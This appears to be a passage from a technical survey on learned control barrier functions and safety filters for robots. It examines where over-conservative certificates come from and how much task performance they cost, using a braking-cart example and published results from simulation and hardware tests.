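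They identify two obstacles. First, a classifier jumps from one extreme value to the other at the edge of the failure set, so the learned value is nearly flat until just before failure and cannot be used to rank actions by risk. They add a penalty that keeps the classifier's slope moderate. Second, reinforcement learning trains mostly on the backup policy's actions, so its estimates are poor for the actions that the nominal policy proposes. To fix this, they train on equal amounts of data from both policies.

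Nakamura and colleagues prove that the slope of the value is at most a constant times the slope of h. A smooth h is therefore sufficient for a smooth value, but their evidence that a steep h causes trouble is experimental. The bound also requires fairly strong discounting on systems where nearby states can move apart. For the cart, with ordinary distances between states, it applies only if λ is above about 0.5.

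In a simulated car test, 41% of unfiltered runs were safe, compared with 100% for either kind of filter using the smooth value. The CBF-style filter reduced the average correction from 2.0 to 1.1. Without the slope penalty, it reduced the correction only from 1.5 to 1.3, and 97% of runs were safe.

The hardware task was to lift an open bag of candy without spilling it. The robot started from three configurations, with 20 trials each.

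| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to a backup policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| CBF-style, without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| CBF-style, with the slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but the switching filter and the filter without the slope penalty turned spills into stalls and left the success rate unchanged. With the slope penalty, the filter guided the robot to a safe grasp in most of those cases. The remaining stalls all came from one starting configuration, where the robot failed to lift the bag in 60% of trials. Nakamura and colleagues attribute these failures to corrections that took the robot into situations absent from its nominal policy's training data. They claim no formal guarantee, because the representation, the dynamics and the value are all learned.

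## Caution under uncertainty and its cost in performance

A certificate is over-conservative if it excludes states or actions that the designer could have known to be safe. Whether a certificate is over-conservative therefore depends on what the designer could have known. Suppose the maker of the cart's brakes guarantees only that they deliver at least half strength. The best possible certificate is then the half-strength set from the previous section (p ≥ v² when v < 0), which has 88% of the largest safe set for full brakes. No training method can certify more, because from every omitted state the cart would hit the wall if its brakes were at their weakest. A designer who knows that the brakes work at full strength could safely include the remaining 12%, so for that designer the same set is over-conservative.

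A simulation that ends safely still proves that an omitted state was safe, but only if it uses the weakest brakes the designer can't rule out. At p = 1 and v = −0.9, the cart stops within 0.81 units even with half-strength brakes, so refusing this state is over-conservative for both designers. At v = −1.2, the cart needs 0.72 units to stop with full brakes and 1.44 with half, so refusing the state is justified until somebody measures the brakes.

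Less caution is justified as more is learned about the system. If a test shows that the brakes deliver at least 80% of full strength, the best certificate grows from 88% to 96%. If a learned set stays the same size after such a test and retraining, something other than uncertainty about the brakes was limiting it.

### Margins for errors in the model or the state

A standard CBF filter assumes that it knows the exact state and that the actuators do what it commands. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, tighten the descent condition to allow for errors in both. For α(B) = cB, their main example becomes

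Ḃ ≤ −cB − γ₁y − γ₂y², with y = ‖∇B(x)·g(x)‖.

The quantity y measures how strongly the control acts on B. If the actuators deliver u + d instead of u, and d is never larger than D, the error adds at most yD to Ḃ. When D ≤ γ₁, the linear term γ₁y offsets this error and the certified set stays invariant. When D is larger, the error left after subtracting both the linear and quadratic terms is (D − γ₁)y − γ₂y², which is at most (D − γ₁)²/(4γ₂). B can then rise to at most (D − γ₁)²/(4cγ₂), so the system may leave the certified set, but only by a limited amount.

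An error in the state estimate works the same way. If the estimate is off by at most δ, and the controller's output changes by at most L per unit change in the state, then the output is off by at most Lδ. The certified set therefore stays invariant for δ ≤ γ₁/L. Raising γ₁ doesn't always help, because it also makes the controller more sensitive to the state, which raises L.

Without input limits, every CBF can include such a margin. With limits, the margin uses up control that would otherwise be available to the certificate. On the cart, a margin γ₁ leaves only a fraction 1 − γ₁ of the braking strength available (taking γ₂ = 0), so a margin of 0.5 gives the half-strength set again. That margin is justified if the actuation error can reach 0.5. But if the error never exceeds 0.1, a margin of 0.1 is enough and keeps 98% of the largest safe set, so choosing 0.5 gives up ten percentage points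 unnecessarily.

Nanayakkara and colleagues varied the margin and the estimation error in a simulation of a wheeled robot in a corridor. The robot had to stay within 1 unit of the center line, while its nominal controller followed a wave that swung out to 2 units. They chose the most misleading error possible, which always made the robot seem further from the wall than it was. Without a margin, the robot left the safe set at errors as small as 0.1. With γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = 1, the violations were smaller but still occurred at that error. With both γ₁ and γ₂ positive, the robot stayed safe until the error passed some threshold. But with γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error of only 0.1, it stayed near the middle of the corridor instead of following the wave.

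The robot did not have to ignore its task to stay safe, since the wave it was meant to track lies inside the corridor about a third of the time. The plot shows how close the robot came to violating the constraint, and the robot that ignored its task did best by that measure. Plotting tracking error as well would have shown how poorly it followed the wave.

A designer can check whether a margin is excessive by logging the errors that occur and seeing whether a smaller margin would have covered them, though the log may miss rare large errors. Nanayakkara and colleagues also propose reducing the loss of performance by letting the margin shrink as the state moves deeper into the certified set. They prove that the guarantee still holds, because the margin keeps its full size on the boundary.

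### Pessimism about actions missing from the data

Some designers have only a fixed log of past runs and can't collect more. A network trained on such a log may output a low B, and so certify safety, at states unlike any in the data. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, add a penalty against this. At each safe state x in the log, they sample random actions v and use a learned model to predict the next state x_v after each one. The penalty, converted to the sign convention used here, is

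w · τ ln Σ exp(−B(x_v)/τ),

averaged over the logged safe states. For a small τ it is close to w times the largest value of −B among the predicted states, so training pushes hardest on whichever of them looks safest. The penalties on labeled states hold B down at the safe states in the log. Unfamiliar states have no such support, and B rises there.

Pessimism away from the data is justified if the log is the only source of information about the dynamics, because the model's predictions get worse there. It may not be justified if an accurate simulator is available. For example, if the log contains only carts slower than 0.5, the pessimistic certificate tends toward the speed-limited set described earlier, which covers 30% of the largest safe set, even though a few simulated stops would show that much higher speeds are safe.

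This penalty can also lead back to an empty certified set. Raising B by one unit everywhere lowers this penalty by w. It raises the penalty on labeled safe states by at most that penalty's weight, and the descent penalty by at most c times its weight. If w is larger than the sum of these two bounds, raising B lowers the loss without limit while the certified set shrinks to nothing. In the settings behind the published results, w is at most 1 and the safe-label weight is 1, so this doesn't happen.

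One test used a simulated robot that sees its surroundings from above and has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The rates below are averages over two nominal controllers trained to imitate the log, with 50 runs each. iDBF is an earlier method that labels unfamiliar states as unsafe.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 29% |
| Neural CBF without pessimism | 73% | 11% |
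| iDBF | 97% | 12% |
| Neural CBF with pessimism | 90% | 0% |

A run can count as both reaching the goal and colliding. Without a filter, at least 24% of runs reached the goal but also hit something, so at most 71% arrived without a collision, compared with 90% for the pessimistic filter. Adding caution to the plain neural CBF improved both safety and task success. The plain CBF evidently made mistakes in unfamiliar states, some of which blocked the robot.

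Tabbara and Sibai show the effect of their own weight w only in pictures of the certified region, but they measured both cost and reward as they varied the caution of iDBF. iDBF first trains a policy to imitate the logged actions. It then samples random actions and labels the next state unsafe if the policy gives the action a probability density below a threshold, so a higher threshold produces more unsafe labels. The tests used Swimmer and Hopper, two simulated robots from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark that are rewarded for moving forward but must respect a speed limit. Cost is the number of steps over the limit divided by 20, and reward is scaled to the range in the data. Both are averaged over five nominal controllers.

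| iDBF threshold | Swimmer cost | Swimmer reward | Hopper cost | Hopper reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 5.78 | 0.43 | 1.30 | 0.35 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5.32 | 0.39 | 2.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 4.38 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 0.36 |
| Every sampled next state unsafe | 6.92 | 0.45 | 1.02 | 0.18 |

On Swimmer, raising the threshold from 10⁻⁸ to 0.1 lowers both cost and reward, as expected from the usual tradeoff. But every setting led to more frequent speed-limit violations than using no filter, and the most cautious labeling was the worst on Swimmer. Nearby states had received opposite labels, which a network can't fit. With a larger network, the Swimmer costs at the three thresholds were 3.85, 7.16 and 5.42, with no consistent trend. Cautious labels therefore don't reliably produce a cautious filter. The pessimistic CBF had costs of 0.59 and 0.31 and rewards of 0.30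 and 0.28, though Tabbara and Sibai picked the best settings and checkpoints for each model, which makes the result look somewhat better.

If another method has as few violations and earns much more reward, that is good evidence that the first method is too cautious. On Swimmer, FISOR, which learns a safe policy directly from logged data, had a cost of 0.01 and a reward of −0.08, below the worst run in the data. A controller that imitated only the safe runs, combined with the pessimistic filter, had a cost of 0.03 and a reward of 0.45, so almost none of the reward FISOR lost was necessary for that level of safety.

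### Certificates inferred from demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write down which states are unsafe, but an expert can demonstrate the task safely. To learn a certificate, an algorithm then has to infer the limits of safety from demonstrations that may never come near them.

*CPED-NCBFs* surrounds each demonstrated state with a small ball. The certified set has to lie inside the union of these balls, and training labels a layer just outside the union as unsafe. Suppose the demonstration is the cart's fastest trip from p = 1.5 to p = 0.5 and the balls have radius 0.1. The certified set can then cover at most about 7% of the largest safe set. If the designer doesn't know where the wall is, this one demonstration doesn't support certifying more under the method's assumptions, but a designer who knows about the wall and the brakes should certify the rest of the largest safe set.

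Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, supplement the expert's demonstrations with a reference controller that pursues the same task but ignores safety. They infer that there is something to avoid where the reference controller would go but the expert doesn't. They train a network to output 1 at states that the reference controller visits when a safety filter is applied to it, and −1 at states that the expert visits. They treat states where the output reaches a threshold as unsafe, update the filter to avoid them, and repeat the process.

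The inference depends on the assumption that the expert deviates for safety. Yang and Sibai point out that if the expert avoids a safe state for some other reason, the method learns to forbid it. In their simplest test, a point robot drove around a round obstacle. The demonstrations clustered near the obstacle, and the learned constraint also marked the open space further out as unsafe.

The table compares the paper's certificate with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, and with a certificate trained on the true labels. Each cell gives the share of runs that collided, then the share that reached the goal.

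| Certificate | Point robot | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| ROCBF | 0%, 9.8% | 75.0%, 0% |
| Inferred constraint | 0%, 80.6% | 17.1%, 77.2% |
| True labels | 0%, 86.2% | 1.5%, 98.0% |

Of the 19.4 percentage points of success that the point robot lost, 5.6 came from not knowing the true labels. The other 13.8 were lost even with true labels, so not knowing the unsafe set can't be the cause. Some of those robots may have stalled behind the obstacle, as in the earlier example of a filter that gets stuck, because the reference controller heads straight for a goal on the far side.

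ROCBF lost another 71 points with no gain in safety. Part of that gap still comes from missing information, since ROCBF doesn't use the reference controller. But it also marked as unsafe some states that the expert had visited, which missing information doesn't justify. Missing information doesn't always make a certificate cautious. On the quadrotor, the inferred labels also marked unsafe states as safe, and the collision rate was 17.1%, against 1.5%.

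Yang and Sibai also varied the threshold for the point robot and for a car that drives at a fixed speed, and plotted collisions and successes for both. A lower threshold labels more states unsafe. They found the results highly sensitive to the threshold and recommend a grid search on validation data. That search can balance safety against success only if someone can recognize a failure, even if they can't define one in advance.

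A single further demonstration that passes safely through a forbidden state shows, at least in hindsight, that forbidding it was too cautious. If the expert keeps avoiding the state, we still can't tell whether forbidding it was too cautious.

### Verifiers that reject valid certificates

A certificate can also be small because a larger valid one would not pass verification. The verifier by Vertovec and colleagues, described earlier, must keep splitting a region while its bounds are too loose to decide whether the certificate holds there.

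Much of the looseness comes from products, such as those of the derivatives of successive network layers. If one factor varies by Δa over a region and the other by Δb, the linear lower bound the verifier uses for their product is too low by at least ΔaΔb/2 somewhere in the region. Halving the region's width roughly halves both ranges, which cuts this error to about a quarter. With enough splitting, the verifier can therefore confirm any condition that holds with some slack, however little.

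Reducing the slack requires more splitting, especially in systems with many state variables. If the error shrinks with the square of the region width, halving the slack means dividing the width by √2. Covering the boundary then takes 1.4 times as many regions in a system with two state variables, where the boundary is a curve, and 5.7 times as many in a system with six. A designer with limited computing time may therefore settle for a smaller set with more slack, although this is an inference from how the bounds work.

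If splitting an undecided region further shows that the certificate holds there, the earlier rejection came from loose bounds. All six of Vertovec and colleagues' benchmarks eventually passed, so in those cases the loose bounds added computing time.

Margins that cover the gaps between samples also make certificates more conservative. If B changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state lies within a distance e of some sample, then requiring B ≤ −Le at the samples labeled safe guarantees B ≤ 0 between them. A steep network needs a large margin, and *CPED-NCBFs* attributes overly restrictive safe sets to this. The paper instead estimates the margin from violations on held-out states, much as conformal calibration sets a filter's threshold. This margin is smaller, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds with high probability for a randomly drawn state rather than for every state.

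### Two views of the tradeoff

Many researchers assume that safety reduces performance. Oh and colleagues cite several papers in which hard constraints appear to interfere with learning and limit the final controller's performance. They also cite studies of controllers that don't account for their safety filter and repeatedly output actions that the filter blocks, which makes the machine chatter back and forth at the safety limit.

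Their own theorem holds that none of this is inherent. It makes four main assumptions:

- A perfect safety filter exists and doesn't change over time.
- Every training run starts in the largest safe set.
- The dynamics and the rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- Future rewards count for less at a constant rate.

Under these assumptions, the system never leaves the largest safe set while training behind the filter. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges behind the filter, provided its usual requirements, such as enough exploration, still hold there. If the learned controller is within ε of the best possible result behind the filter, the controller and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy.

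The proof of the last claim compares two problems. In one, the agent may choose only safe actions. In the other, it may choose any action a in state s, and the filter φ replaces it with φ(s, a). Let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward for an action plus the discounted value of what follows. Then

max of Q(s, φ(s, a)) over all actions = max of Q(s, a) over safe actions.

The two sides are equal. The left side can't be larger, because a perfect filter outputs only safe actions, and it can't be smaller, because the agent can propose any safe action and the filter will pass it unchanged. The two problems therefore have the same equation for the value of the best policy. Discounting makes that equation a contraction with a single solution, so the best values are equal in every state.

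The second half of this argument fails if the filter protects a smaller control-invariant set. The agent can then no longer take some safe actions, whatever it proposes, and the equality becomes "at most." The agent stays safe and the learning algorithm still converges, but only to the best policy inside the smaller set, and more training can't recover any lost performance.

How much this caution slows the cart depends on the task. The cart's fastest trip from rest at p = 1.5 to rest at p = 0.5 stays inside the half-strength set and touches its boundary only at p = 1, so a filter that acts only at the boundary doesn't slow it. The fastest trip from the same start to rest at the wall takes 2.45 units of time in the largest safe set and 3.0 in the half-strength set, because the cart has to start braking at p = 1 instead of p = 0.75.

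Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car. In one, the car drives to a goal among four pillars inside a walled square. In the other, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the walls. They trained the same learning algorithm with each of two filters and with no filter, using five random seeds. One filter uses the simulation test described earlier, which gives a fallback policy up to 100 steps to stop the car. The other uses a learned value function.

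The simulating filter allowed no violations during training. The learned filter allowed some, but fewer than both baselines, the unfiltered algorithm and a method that limits the expected number of violations. On the goal task, both filtered controllers matched the unfiltered one. On the circle task, the controller with the simulating filter earned more reward than all the others and learned faster, probably because it wasted less training on crashes.

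These results support the theorem's practical advice more than the theorem itself, since neither filter is perfect. The simulating filter blocks any safe action after which its fallback can't stop the car in time. The unfiltered baseline isn't the best safe policy either. It lost all future reward when it crashed, so it also had to learn caution. For the learned filter, Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations. Results for every threshold tried would have shown more about how much caution reduces performance than results for only the chosen ones, 0.4 and 0.1.

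The simulating filter also has an exact model of the car, so the experiment leaves out uncertainty, the main reason for deliberate caution. The theorem allows for uncertainty by requiring a safe action to be safe under every possible outcome, but this hides the resulting loss of performance. If the cart's brakes could deliver anything from half to full strength at each step, the largest safe set in this sense would be the 88% set. Under the theorem, a filter for that set would count as perfect, with no loss.

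### Where the lost performance comes from

The two views are compatible if we measure each loss against its own reference point. Suppose the cart starts at rest at p = 1.5 and has to reach the wall as soon as possible, and training has produced a certificate that needlessly limits its speed to 0.5.

| What the cart may do | Time to reach the wall |
|---|---|
| Anything, including crash into it | 1.73 |
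| Stay in the largest safe set for full brakes | 2.45 |
| Stay in the best set for brakes of at least half strength | 3.00 |
| Stay in that set and below a speed of 0.5 | 3.75 |

The increase from 1.73 to 2.45 is unavoidable if the cart must stay safe. The theorem is consistent with this because it compares the filtered controller with the best safe policy, not the best policy overall. On tasks where the fastest route is also safe, there is no such increase.

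The step to 3.00 comes from limited information. A designer who can't learn more can't avoid it, but the brakes in this example are easy to test. If their strength is constant and the cart can measure it by braking briefly on the way, the cart can switch to the larger set before p = 1 and arrive almost as early as with full knowledge. Better state estimates, more varied logs and further demonstrations similarly reduce the caution that comes from other sources.

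The last 0.75 units come from training alone, and a better certificate would recover them without more information about the cart. Much of the worst performance in the published comparisons also appears to come from training. FISOR's reward on Swimmer is the clearest case, because another method achieved nearly the same cost with far more reward. The iDBF filters made the robots less safe on Swimmer and Hopper, so those results don't show performance being traded for safety.

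A designer can rarely compute the middle rows of such a table for a real machine, but can compare the certificate with another built from the same information. If the other certificate has no more violations and completes the task more often, the original loses at least the difference in completion rate because of its training method.
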